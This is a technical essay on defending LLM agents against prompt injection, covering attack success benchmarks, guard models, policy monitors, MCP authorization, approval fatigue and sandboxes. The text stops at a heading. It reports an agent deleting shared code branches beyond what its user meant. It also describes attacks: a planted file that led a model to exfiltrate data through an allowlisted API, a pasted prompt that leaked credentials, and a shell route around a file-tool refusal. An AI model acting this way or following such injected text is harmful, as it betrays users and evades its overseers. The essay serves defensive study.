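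This reasoning explains why a model cannot guarantee security, but not how often attacks succeed. A model could still fail so rarely that few people would care.

### How well training and detectors work

Developers train models to put the developer's system message ahead of the user's messages, and to treat text in tool results as having no authority. They train on examples in which a tool result contradicts the user, and reward outputs that continue with the user's task. David C notes that even simple tags around outside text can also make an attack harder.

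An *injection detector* is a separate classifier that looks for attacks. Anthropic's detectors, which it calls probes, inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In a setting called auto mode, a second classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Such detectors can recognise attacks in new wording, which a list of forbidden phrases cannot do. David C advises against these lists because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

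Anthropic publishes detailed measurements in its system cards, the documents that describe its tests of a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, includes a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan with 1,804 attacks from public competitions. Without any detectors for prompt injection, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. For the previous model, Fable 5, the 15-attempt figure was 6.5%. The best model from another company reached 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. (Anthropic announced a successor, Fable 5.2, in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

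Progress has been quick in other settings too. In February 2026, Anthropic released figures on attacks against Claude Opus 4.6 as it operated a computer through its graphical interface. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In the September test of Fable 5.1 on similar tasks, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded. Smaller models have improved as well, including Claude Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026).

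### Repeated attempts

A low rate for one attempt can still mean a high chance of eventual success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attack has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reducing the success rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts again has about a 63% chance. An attempt may require only sending an email, and an attacker who sends the same invitation to thousands of people does not need it to work on any particular one.

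Real attempts are rarely independent. The table compares the formula's predictions with measured results for Fable 5.1 and the older Claude Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. For Fable 5.1, the last column gives the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted | Measured |
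|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Fable 5.1, browser, no detectors | 2.64% | 10 | 23% | 9% (10 of 110) |
| Fable 5.1, coding, no detectors | 9.26% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78% (31 of 40) |
| Fable 5.1, coding, with detectors | 2.05% | 200 | 98% | 45% (18 of 40) |

The formula overestimates the risk in every row, and the gap is widest in some of the tests with many attempts. One reason is that an attack may work repeatedly in one scenario and never in another, so the average rate describes neither. Another is that attempts resemble each other, and a model that ignores one version of an attack will probably ignore a close copy.

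In other cases the formula is too optimistic, because an attacker who studies each failure can improve the next attempt. However, a burst of strange requests may attract attention. David C therefore recommends logging failed tool calls, which may show that someone is still refining an attack.

The calculation is therefore a poor forecast for any particular system, but it shows that a developer needs to know how many attempts the attacker was allowed in the test behind a published rate. A reader who saw only the 4.7% rate for Opus 4.5 would have badly misjudged the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

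### The objection that robust models are enough

A defender of robust models can accept all of this and still doubt that the remaining risk justifies building controls around the model. Such controls take engineering work, slow the agent down and sometimes block legitimate tasks, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes. Measured attack success rates have also fallen to zero in some settings. In Anthropic's browser test of Fable 5.1 with auto mode on, no attack succeeded in any of the 110 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a similar result for Claude Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, only months after OpenAI had said that the problem might never be fully solved. Unlike test attackers, real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up, and they cannot make hundreds of attempts without risking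 discovery.

These are large improvements, and they may be enough for a low-stakes assistant. But a success rate depends on the attacker as well as the model. Gray Swan also attacks models with Shade, an automated tool that learns from its failures. In a coding test with 40 scenarios, one version of Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts. A stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts in the same scenarios. Detectors reduced that rate to 18.21%, but in every scenario at least one of its 200 attempts still succeeded. Anthropic considers this a stress test rather than a realistic threat, because Gray Swan had trained the tool on the scenarios used to test it, but the 2.68% rate would still have been a poor guide to what a better attacker could do.

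The browser results are also limited because the attacks in the 110 scenarios were built to work on an older model, Opus 4.7. The test therefore does not show how well attacks designed specifically against Fable 5.1 with auto mode on would work. Even if future attacks resembled the tested ones, zero successes in 110 scenarios would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.7%. Researchers have defeated many published defences by adapting their attacks to the particular defence.

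Users also may not get the model they chose, which exposes them to the weaknesses of whichever model answers. When a filter judged that a request to Fable 5.1 concerned hacking, the system sent it to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the stronger version of Shade, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. This is encouraging evidence about Fable 5.1, although the filter may have diverted the most dangerous attacks away from it.

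Ranking instructions by source also has a weakness that better training may not fix. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), a post on a technology blog, the model became worse at resisting malicious text that users paste in themselves. Pasted text is part of the user's message, so it gets the user's rank even if a stranger wrote it, and the harness has no record of where the user copied it from.

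That result also illustrates an advantage that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes to explicit rules. If an administrator only removes a permission, every action that the old policy blocked remains blocked. Retraining a model offers no such assurance, because it can improve resistance to one kind of attack and weaken resistance to another. People can also read a policy and check it against a specification, whereas they can only test a model. The policy may still not express what its author wanted, and some critics doubt that any containment will hold against a sufficiently capable model.

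*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) considers it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on the current kind of language model. It points to computer vision, where more than ten years of research have produced no dependable defence against images altered to fool classifiers. This is a judgement from experience and not a proof. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise offers as a conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model.

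David C applies the argument through a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, the schedule assistant could no longer search the user's mail after reading the outsider's invitation, because the outsider has no right to search it. Taken literally, the rule would also stop the assistant from sending the schedule to the user's boss. Some designs avoid this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the part of the agent that chooses tools.

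### Why a second model does not settle the matter

Developers can have a second language model, called a guard, approve each action before the harness runs it. This puts the check outside the first model, but the guard also reads its input as a stream of tokens, and an attacker can write text intended to mislead both. A guard that receives only the proposed tool call is less exposed to such text, but the call's arguments may contain the attacker's words. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attackers got past a model and its guard by combining separate attacks on each.

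Shared weaknesses also reduce the protection a second layer adds. Suppose a model and a guard each miss one attack in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one attack in a hundred gets past both, but if they miss the same attacks, the guard adds nothing. Anthropic reasons that its two detectors act at different points, one on incoming data and the other on outgoing actions, so an attacker must defeat both. That should make their mistakes less alike, though not independent.

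*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to using a guard model as the reference monitor, even though security engineers accept some other protections that depend on chance. Someone could in principle guess an encryption key, but mathematicians can calculate how unlikely that is if certain well-studied problems are as hard as they seem. Nobody has a comparable calculation for a guard model. Nor can anyone prove the model correct, because there is no exact specification of which actions it should allow in which circumstances.

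Few of these criticisms justify removing the training or the detectors. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that detectors make attacks harder. In Anthropic's test with the stronger version of Shade, the probes cut the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* favours a combination in which models interpret requests and plan, while independent software authorises protected actions.

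Each layer can catch mistakes that the other misses. A rule that permits email only to the user's boss will block the message to the outsider, however convincing the invitation was, but it will let a false schedule go to the boss because it checks only the recipient. A robust model might flag the entry as suspicious and ask the user about it.

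## Checking each tool call against a policy

Enforcing a rule that permits email only to the user's boss requires a reference monitor, which can be part of the harness or a separate gateway. The monitor is ordinary code with a written policy, so it returns the same result for the same request, regardless of what text led the model to make the request.

### One tool call, from request to log

Suppose the hostile invitation has influenced the schedule assistant, and the model requests an email to the outsider. The request goes through five steps:

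1. The harness parses the model's output into a tool name and a set of named arguments, here a recipient, a subject and a body. It rejects the request if the tool does not exist or the arguments do not fit the tool's schema.
2. The harness adds the caller, meaning the user and the task in progress. It takes these from the user's login and session, because an attacker who influenced the model's output could otherwise claim to be anyone.
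3. The monitor compares the tool, arguments and caller with the policy. It then allows the call, refuses it or asks a person.
4. If the monitor allows the call, the harness runs exactly the request that the monitor checked. If not, the harness returns the refusal to the model as a tool result.
5. The monitor records the request, the decision and the rule it applied in a log that the agent cannot change.

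A short policy for this task could look like this, with the monitor applying the first rule that fits:

```
TASK: send today's schedule to the user's boss

ALLOW   read_calendar   if the date is today
ALLOW   send_email      if the recipient is the user's boss
                        and there are no attachments
                        and this task has sent no email yet
ASK     send_email      if the recipient is in the user's contacts
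REFUSE  everything else
```

The email to the outsider fits none of the first three rules, so the monitor blocks it. It also blocks the mailbox search. The boss's address comes from the company directory, where a calendar entry cannot change it. To enforce the limit of one email, the monitor has to keep a record of earlier calls.

The last line makes refusal the default, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975. If the policy's author forgets a rule, the user notices that something does not work and complains. With the opposite default, a forgotten rule would allow a call that should have been refused, and the mistake might go unnoticed until someone exploited it.

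After a tool call is refused, the model can look for another way to finish the task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes software that stops the model and asks the user after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, in case the model is repeatedly trying to do something the user would not want.

The monitor also needs reliable information about what each tool does. An MCP server can attach *annotations* that describe a tool's behaviour, for example that it only reads data. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) forbids clients to rely on these annotations unless they trust the server. A dishonest server could describe a file-deleting tool as harmless.

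The same document lets gateways see some arguments without reading the message body. A server's developer can mark an argument, and the client copies it into an HTTP header. Other machines that handle the traffic can also read headers, so developers should not mark arguments that contain personal information. That would normally rule out an email recipient's address, so a gateway enforcing the schedule policy would still have to read the body.

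### Credentials that the model never sees

Tools need credentials to act for the user. An *access token* is a string that a service issues to a program, usually after the user consents. The program sends the token with each request. The token's *scopes* are the operations it allows, such as reading a calendar or sending mail.

Suppose the schedule assistant has a single token for the user's whole account. When the outsider's text leads the model to request a mail search, the mail provider receives a valid token and a well-formed request, with nothing to show that an outsider prompted it. The assistant is then a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. If the token covered only reading the calendar and sending mail, the provider would refuse the search even if the monitor had mistakenly allowed it.

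A broad token also does more damage if stolen. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attacker who finds such a token in a leaked log and can use it to reach unrelated data and tools. Revoking the token would interrupt everything the user does through it. The guidance recommends starting with a few low-risk scopes and requesting more when an operation needs them. Short-lived tokens also help, because a stolen one soon stops working.

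The harness or tool server can keep the token and attach it only after the monitor allows a call. The token then never enters the model's context, so injected text cannot make the model repeat it in a reply or put it in a web address. OpenSSH protects its private key in a similar way.

Hiding the token does not prevent misuse through calls that the monitor allows. Scopes are also usually coarse. For example, permission to send mail rarely specifies who can receive it. The MCP guidance lists relying on a token's scopes without further checks on the server as a common mistake.

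### What MCP requires

Authorization remains optional in the July 2026 specification, and the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) apply only to HTTP connections. Servers that run on the user's machine and communicate through standard input and output should instead take their credentials from the environment.

For servers that do use authorization over HTTP, the main requirements concern where a token is valid:

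- The client must send the token with every request, in a header and never in the web address.
- When it requests a token, the client must name the server it intends to use it with.
- The server must check that the token was meant for it, and reject any other.
- The server must not pass the client's token on to another service.

The ban on forwarding tokens applies to any server that calls another service. If the assistant's mail server has to contact the mail provider, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires it to use a separate token from the provider's own authorization system. If it forwarded the client's token, the request could appear in the provider's logs under the wrong program's name. If several services accepted the same token, an attacker who broke into one could use the token at the others.

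A related risk arises when a server connects many clients to an outside service under one identity. Once the user has consented to that identity, the outside service may skip the consent screen later. An attacker's client could then access the user's account without the user having approved that client. The specification therefore requires the server to obtain consent for each client separately.

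The rules on scopes are weaker. They recommend but do not require that clients request only the scopes they need. If a server does not specify the scopes for an operation, the client requests every scope the server advertises. Servers are supposed to advertise only a minimal set, but the guidance lists advertising everything as another common mistake. When a later operation needs more scopes, the client requests them together with the ones it already had. This avoids repeated consent screens, but an agent tends to accumulate permissions during a long task and keep those it no longer needs.

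### Servers that do not check who is calling

A server with a valid token can still use it for the wrong caller. Suppose a mail server gets the user's permission once, at startup, and keeps the resulting token. If the server does not check who sends each later request, any program that can reach it can send mail as the user without stealing the token.

Huang, Dai and colleagues call this problem *caller identity confusion* in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (March 2026), which analyzes 6,137 MCP server projects written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Their program, MCPAuthChecker, found where each project's code starts to run a tool call. It then followed the possible paths from there to sensitive operations, such as running a command, reading a file or contacting another service, and looked for a check on that particular call. If a check's effect was unclear from the code,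 the program ran the server and sent test calls to see whether they succeeded.

The analysis classed 2,846 projects (46.4%) as insecure because they had no authorization check, reused an old result or checked inconsistently. Popular projects were not reliably more secure. A separate review of 87 MCP-related projects with more than 1,000 GitHub stars found eight with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands remotely.

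When the researchers tested the program on 100 projects, it detected 92.3% of the authorization checks in the Python projects and 90.1% in the others, with false positive rates below 5%. Because it missed more checks than it falsely reported, it may have labelled some secure servers insecure.

A larger uncertainty is how many of the 2,846 servers an attacker could reach. The researchers assume an attacker can send requests to the server. For the live tests, they put all servers behind the same proxy, including those meant for one client on one machine. A local server that takes its credentials from its environment, as the specification recommends, might therefore count as insecure even if no other program can contact it. This makes the 46.4% figure better evidence of how developers write servers than of how many users are exposed.

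Huang and colleagues blame developers' implementations rather than the specification, although they note that MCP does not prescribe how a server should tie stored authorization to a caller. Even a server that does this correctly can identify only which client sent a request, not whose text prompted it.

### An experiment with a planner, gate, executor and auditor

How much protection a policy check provides has to be measured. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Qishuai Jing (2026) built and tested a system on the principle that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive action. A planner drafts actions, a policy gate decides on them, an executor runs the approved ones, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The software has 1,635 lines of Python and a 17-rule policy. Jing assumes that the attacker fully controls the agent's output but cannot change the gate,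 the policy or the log.

The gate accepts a request as either a text shell command or a structured record. Shell commands are hard to judge because there are many ways to write a command with the same effect. A structured record contains an operation from a fixed list, full file paths and typed arguments, so the gate does not have to interpret shell syntax.

Each approval covers the exact bytes that will run, and the executor accepts it only once. Jing added both restrictions after tests showed they were needed. An early version checked only the description of an action, so the agent could get approval for a harmless file and then swap its contents. In two of seven such tests, the system deleted a decoy file. After the fix, none of the seven attempts ran.

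The benchmark has 313 cases, including 54 legitimate tasks and 122 attempts to get a forbidden action past the gate by disguising it. Five of those attempts could not have run on any system, so the attack success rates below are out of 117.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that compares command text with rules | 43.6% | 0% |
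| Full design without a sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full design with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The last two configurations differ only in the sandbox, so the fall from 30.8% to 7.7% is due to the operating system, not the policy gate. Some disguised commands did not match the gate's rules, but the operating system could still stop them from changing a protected file. The earlier fall from 43.6% to 30.8% is harder to attribute because several features changed at once.

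The sandbox also caused the refusals of legitimate tasks. The gate allowed work in the project folder and the temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's working folder. Six of the 54 legitimate tasks hit such limits after the gate had approved them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 22%.

The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable test, and five of those (7.6%) had an effect. The simulation had predicted none of these five successes, even though the two rates are close. Three of the five deleted files inside the folder where the agent was allowed to work, and only one was a clear escape. All the tests ran on one Windows computer, so other systems may give different results.

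For comparison, Jing instructed three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then asked them to judge 150 of the cases. Between 89.8% and 100% of the disguised attacks succeeded, depending on the model. These figures count every request for approval as granted, so a model that followed the instruction and asked still failed the test. The gate's figures follow the same rule, which makes the comparison fairer, but neither set shows what would happen if an attentive person answered the requests.

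The tests also exposed faults that a review of the design had missed. A programming error made the gate refuse some structured requests that it should have considered, so the system looked stricter when part of it was broken. The log also lost 9.66% of its records when two processes wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. Nothing in the log would have shown an investigator that records were missing. A file lock stopped the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower.

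### Writing the policy

The schedule policy is easy to write because the task is small and fixed. A phone app's developer also knows in advance what the app is for and can choose its permissions from a list. But an agent's user describes a new task each time in ordinary language, and the task may change partway through.

Suppose the user instead asks the assistant to send her boss today's schedule and sort out any clashes. If two meetings overlap, the assistant has to move one and email the attendees. It gets their names from the calendar entry, which an outsider may have written. A policy that permits email only to the boss would stop the assistant from finishing the job, but one that permits email to anyone named in today's entries would let the outsider add an address.

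In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the ideal policy as the smallest set of actions that fulfils the user's request, and they count any other action by the agent as privilege escalation. They acknowledge that this set is often unknown in advance. Their system, SEAgent, avoids predicting it by assigning security attributes to each agent, tool and database. Its rules use these attributes and the sequence of calls so far to determine whether to block a call, allow it or ask the user. For example, a rule could require approval before an agent that has read a stranger's message opens a door.

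SEAgent stopped every attack in its benchmarks and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues assume that the tools come from a trusted source and that an agent oversteps only when outside text prompts it to. The result therefore does not cover malicious plugins or an agent's own mistakes.

A check on low-level actions also cannot determine what they mean. The monitor can compare an email's recipient with a list, but it cannot determine whether the body contains a schedule or a confidential contract. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this the *semantic gap*. In conventional software, different layers make different decisions. For example, the operating system controls which files a browser may write, and the browser controls which cookies each website receives. An agent turns a broad request directly into tool calls, with no layer in between where someone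 could precisely state a rule such as "do not share sensitive data".

General-purpose tools widen the gap. A rule that allows an agent to run Python permits almost anything, because a Python program can read files, delete them or contact other computers.

Researchers have designed languages for writing such policies. Jing mentions Progent, which sets fixed limits on tool calls, and AgentSpec, a small language for rules that apply while an agent runs. These systems can enforce a policy reliably, but if someone supplies a poor policy, the result will be poor too.

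A developer can also have a language model write the policy from the user's request. This suits tasks nobody anticipated, and the policy is still a set of explicit rules that ordinary software can enforce. But the model may misunderstand the request, and if it reads an attacker's text while writing the policy, that text may influence the rules. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, existing systems usually accept the model's policy without validating it.

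Verification can help with part of this. A program can check that a formal policy never allows email to leave the company, but it cannot check whether the user wanted that restriction. For a full guarantee, the request and the policy would have to agree on every decision in every situation the agent could reach. Ordinary language is too ambiguous for an exact test of this, so any automated check can itself be wrong. The paper identifies three open problems:

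- Someone has to define the terms a request leaves vague, such as which data is sensitive and which websites are trustworthy.
- Researchers need to find out whether limiting the form of requests and policies would make checks reliable enough to be useful.
- Tools that translate requests into policies need a known limit on how far the two can diverge, including when the task changes.

Judging what a user has authorized is hard. Anthropic's auto mode first allows certain calls under fixed rules, including reading files and making edits inside the project, and sends the rest to a model that judges whether the user authorized them. In one of the company's internal incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent began deleting branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

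In Anthropic's tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though 52 cases are too few for a precise rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for it. Whoever writes a policy has to make the same judgement about what the user has permitted, but in advance.

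### Asking a person

When a policy cannot settle a case, the monitor can ask the user, who knows what she meant. Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It also recommends showing the user the call's arguments before the call runs, so that she has a chance to notice data going to the wrong place.

People stop paying attention when they see too many such requests, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure does not prove that users are careless. But 62% of users had at some point turned the checks off or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

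A controlled experiment gives more direct evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and the testers refused only six of those it allowed.

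Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used it to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. The decline over a session is harder to explain by low stakes, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

Anthropic also reviewed real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own settings, so differences in the work they were doing may explain part of the gap.

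Users seem to engage more with some questions than with others. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of these rejections are presumably about the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they show that people read plans before answering. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

In Jing's system, the monitor treats a request for approval as refused if nobody answers within a fixed time, so an agent working overnight cannot gain a permission just because nobody was there to object. An agent can still try to persuade the person who does answer, and Jing did not test how often that would work.

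The schedule policy requires the user's approval only for email to a contact other than her boss, so on most days she would see no prompt. Any prompt would need to show the recipient and the full message, because a request simply to allow the mail tool would look the same whether the email contained the schedule or a stolen contract.

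## Running tools and code in a sandbox

A policy check helps little with a tool that runs Python, because the monitor cannot reliably predict what a program will do. Suppose the schedule assistant gains such a tool so that it can chart the day's meetings. If the hostile calendar entry has influenced the model, the program it writes may draw the chart and also copy the user's private files.

A sandbox works without anyone having to predict what the program will do. The operating system, or a layer beneath it, applies fixed limits to the program as it runs and to any other program it starts. These limits hold "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests", as Anthropic writes in its Claude Code documentation. In Qishuai Jing's experiment, adding a sandbox stopped most of the disguised attacks that had got past the policy gate.

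### What a sandbox restricts

A sandbox can limit four things, and the chart program needs little of any of them.

- Files: the program sees only the folders it needs, some of them read-only. The chart program needs the day's calendar data and one folder for its output.
- Processes: the program cannot see or interfere with other programs on the machine. The sandbox can also cap its memory and processor time, and block system functions that it has no reason to use.
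- Network: the program can contact only approved computers, or none.
- Credentials: passwords and access keys stay outside, because any code in the sandbox can use a key it can read.

File and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, a program could send out every file it can read. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a program without file limits could escape the sandbox and gain network access. For example, it could change a settings file that an unrestricted program loads later.

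Read-only access can still expose secrets, because developers often leave passwords and keys in their project folders. Anthropic's developer guide *Securely deploying AI agents* lists common files that contain them and suggests copying only the source code into the sandbox. If the agent has to change files, the sandbox can store the changes in a separate layer for a person to inspect and then apply or discard.

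The sandbox should also be temporary. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which proposes a design for running agents on shared clusters, recommends a new sandbox for every session. If one sandbox served several users in turn, anything an attacker left in it could affect the next user.

### Four kinds of sandbox

The *kernel* is the core of an operating system and has full control of the machine. Other programs must go through it to open a file or send data, using requests called *system calls*. A flaw in the kernel may let a program escape its sandbox, so sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host machine's kernel the confined program can reach.

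With process-level restrictions, the program runs as an ordinary process on the host, and the kernel enforces extra rules on it. Claude Code uses this method, through Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux.

A *container* gives the program its own view of the file system, the running processes and the network, but the program still sends its system calls to the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a sandbox for agents, points out that all the containers on a machine are therefore exposed to any bug in that kernel.

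*gVisor* puts a substitute kernel between the container and the host's kernel. The substitute is a *user-space* program, which means it runs without the host kernel's privileges, and it handles most system calls itself. An attacker has to find a flaw in gVisor first, and even then has only limited access to the host's kernel.

A *virtual machine* has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware, and the processor enforces its separation from the host. A *microVM* is a small virtual machine with most of the simulated devices removed, so that it starts quickly and has fewer points of attack. To reach the host, an attacker has to defeat the *virtual machine monitor*, the software that runs the microVM. *SideKernel* (2026) notes that Amazon's cloud business and several companies that sell sandboxes for agents run customers' code in microVMs under a monitor called Firecracker.

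| Kind of sandbox | What it shares with the host | What an escape requires | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process-level restrictions | The kernel | A kernel flaw or a gap in the rules | Very little |
| Container | The kernel | A kernel flaw or a careless setting | Some set-up, little loss of speed |
| gVisor | The kernel, mostly out of reach | A flaw in gVisor, and then a way through what remains | Slower system calls, especially for files |
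| MicroVM | The hardware and the virtual machine monitor | A flaw in the monitor or its simulated devices | Start-up time and memory |

How much this overhead matters depends on the work. According to Anthropic, gVisor adds almost no time to pure calculation but roughly doubles the time of a simple system call. Programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower, which could make gVisor impractical for compiling a large project. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents at work in healthcare, reports much smaller slowdowns. Each new network connection took 2 to 5 milliseconds longer, and file reads took 20 to 40% longer. Those agents spent 500 to 3,000 milliseconds waiting for each response from the model, so users would hardly have noticed the added delays.

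Firecracker can start a microVM in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory, by Anthropic's figures. That delay is negligible in an hour-long coding session, but *Sandlock* (2026) considers agents that make many tiny calls, such as running a Python program that finishes in 50 milliseconds. Starting a new microVM for each of those calls would more than triple the time it takes. Sandlock instead uses process-level restrictions and aims to start in under 10 milliseconds. Operators can also keep a pool of sandboxes running and assign them as sessions begin.

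A company may need several kinds of sandbox at once. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the system in which the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek trains its agents. The system runs most software engineering and general tool use in containers, because they start quickly and many fit on one machine. It runs security-sensitive tasks in Firecracker microVMs, which use more memory and take longer to start.

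The table's order reflects how each kind works, not measured escape rates. Anthropic warns that a virtual machine is not automatically safer than gVisor, because the virtual machine's security depends heavily on its monitor and simulated devices. *SideKernel* treats containers as weaker than microVMs but leaves open how microVMs compare with Seatbelt. A program running under Seatbelt shares the host's kernel, but that kernel also enforces a policy on what the program may request.

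### Outbound proxies and allowlists

The chart program can run with no network at all. A coding agent usually cannot, because it has to download software packages and exchange code with a server. The common solution is to remove the sandbox's direct connection to the network and leave one route out, through a *proxy*. This is a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests for it. The proxy works from an *allowlist*, a list of approved destinations, and handles a request in four steps:

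1. A program in the sandbox asks the proxy to connect it to a named computer.
2. The proxy looks for the name on the allowlist. If the name is missing, the proxy refuses or asks the user.
3. If the destination requires a credential, the proxy can add it. The program in the sandbox holds only a meaningless placeholder.
4. The proxy forwards the request and records it.

*Tracekit Box* restricts the third step further. Its proxy inserts the real credential only for exact destinations and only in one header. It blocks requests that contain the placeholder anywhere else, and it removes the credential from replies in case the service repeats it.

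Most web traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary proxy can read the name of the computer that a program claims to be contacting but not the content of the request. Anthropic acknowledges that code in Claude Code's sandbox may be able to exploit this to reach computers that are not on the list. A stricter proxy decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again, but this takes more effort to set up because programs in the sandbox have to accept the proxy's own certificate. A proxy also has to decrypt a request before it can replace a placeholder inside it.

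Even a correct allowlist can let data out. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can reach only destinations on an allowlist. One of these is Anthropic's API, which Cowork needs to function. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack that an outside researcher reported. A malicious file in the user's folder contained instructions for the model and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The model followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The proxy approved the connection because the API was on the allowlist, so the files got out without any breach of the virtual machine.

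The allowlist included a computer that, among many other functions, stored files for anyone with an account. Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use everything the destination can do. It fixed the problem with a proxy that inspects requests to the API and passes only those with the session's own token, so an attacker's key no longer works. A developer who allows a large code-hosting site has the same problem, because anyone can open an account there and receive data.

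### The sandboxed shell in Claude Code

Claude Code offers a sandbox for the shell commands the model requests. By default, those commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. The list of approved network destinations starts empty. Because the operating system enforces these limits, Claude Code can run most sandboxed commands without asking the user. *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use.

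The 84% figure measures only the drop in permission prompts. Fewer prompts should help with approval fatigue, since users can give more attention to those that remain, but the figure does not show whether they do, or how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped.

The default limits on reading are much looser than those on writing. A sandboxed command can read almost the entire computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the user blocks them. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup instructions, the prompt told the model to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The model did so in 24 of 25 trials. Its training offered little protection because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment, which keep credential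 files out of reach or block the outgoing request, would reliably stop such an attack. With the sandbox's default settings, the command could have read the file. The network limit would have triggered a permission request, but the employee who had already been fooled would have been the one to answer it.

Several other defaults favour convenience. The sandbox is off until someone turns it on, and it does not work on Windows without a Linux layer. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can request to run it again outside. Depending on the settings, the user, a classifier or an existing rule that allows the command can approve the retry. Administrators can turn off these retries and prevent Claude Code from starting without a sandbox.

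Claude Code sandboxes only shell commands. Its own tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside the sandbox under separate permission rules, and MCP servers on the user's machine run with the user's full access. A sandbox rule that stops shell commands from reading a file therefore does not stop the file-reading tool from reading it.

A restriction on the file tool may also fail to cover the shell. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI and found that when the file tool refused to write a file, the agent could write it through the shell. Each tool had its own check, and none covered every route to the file. To close such gaps, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or its standalone sandbox.

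### Separating the loop, the execution environment and the credentials

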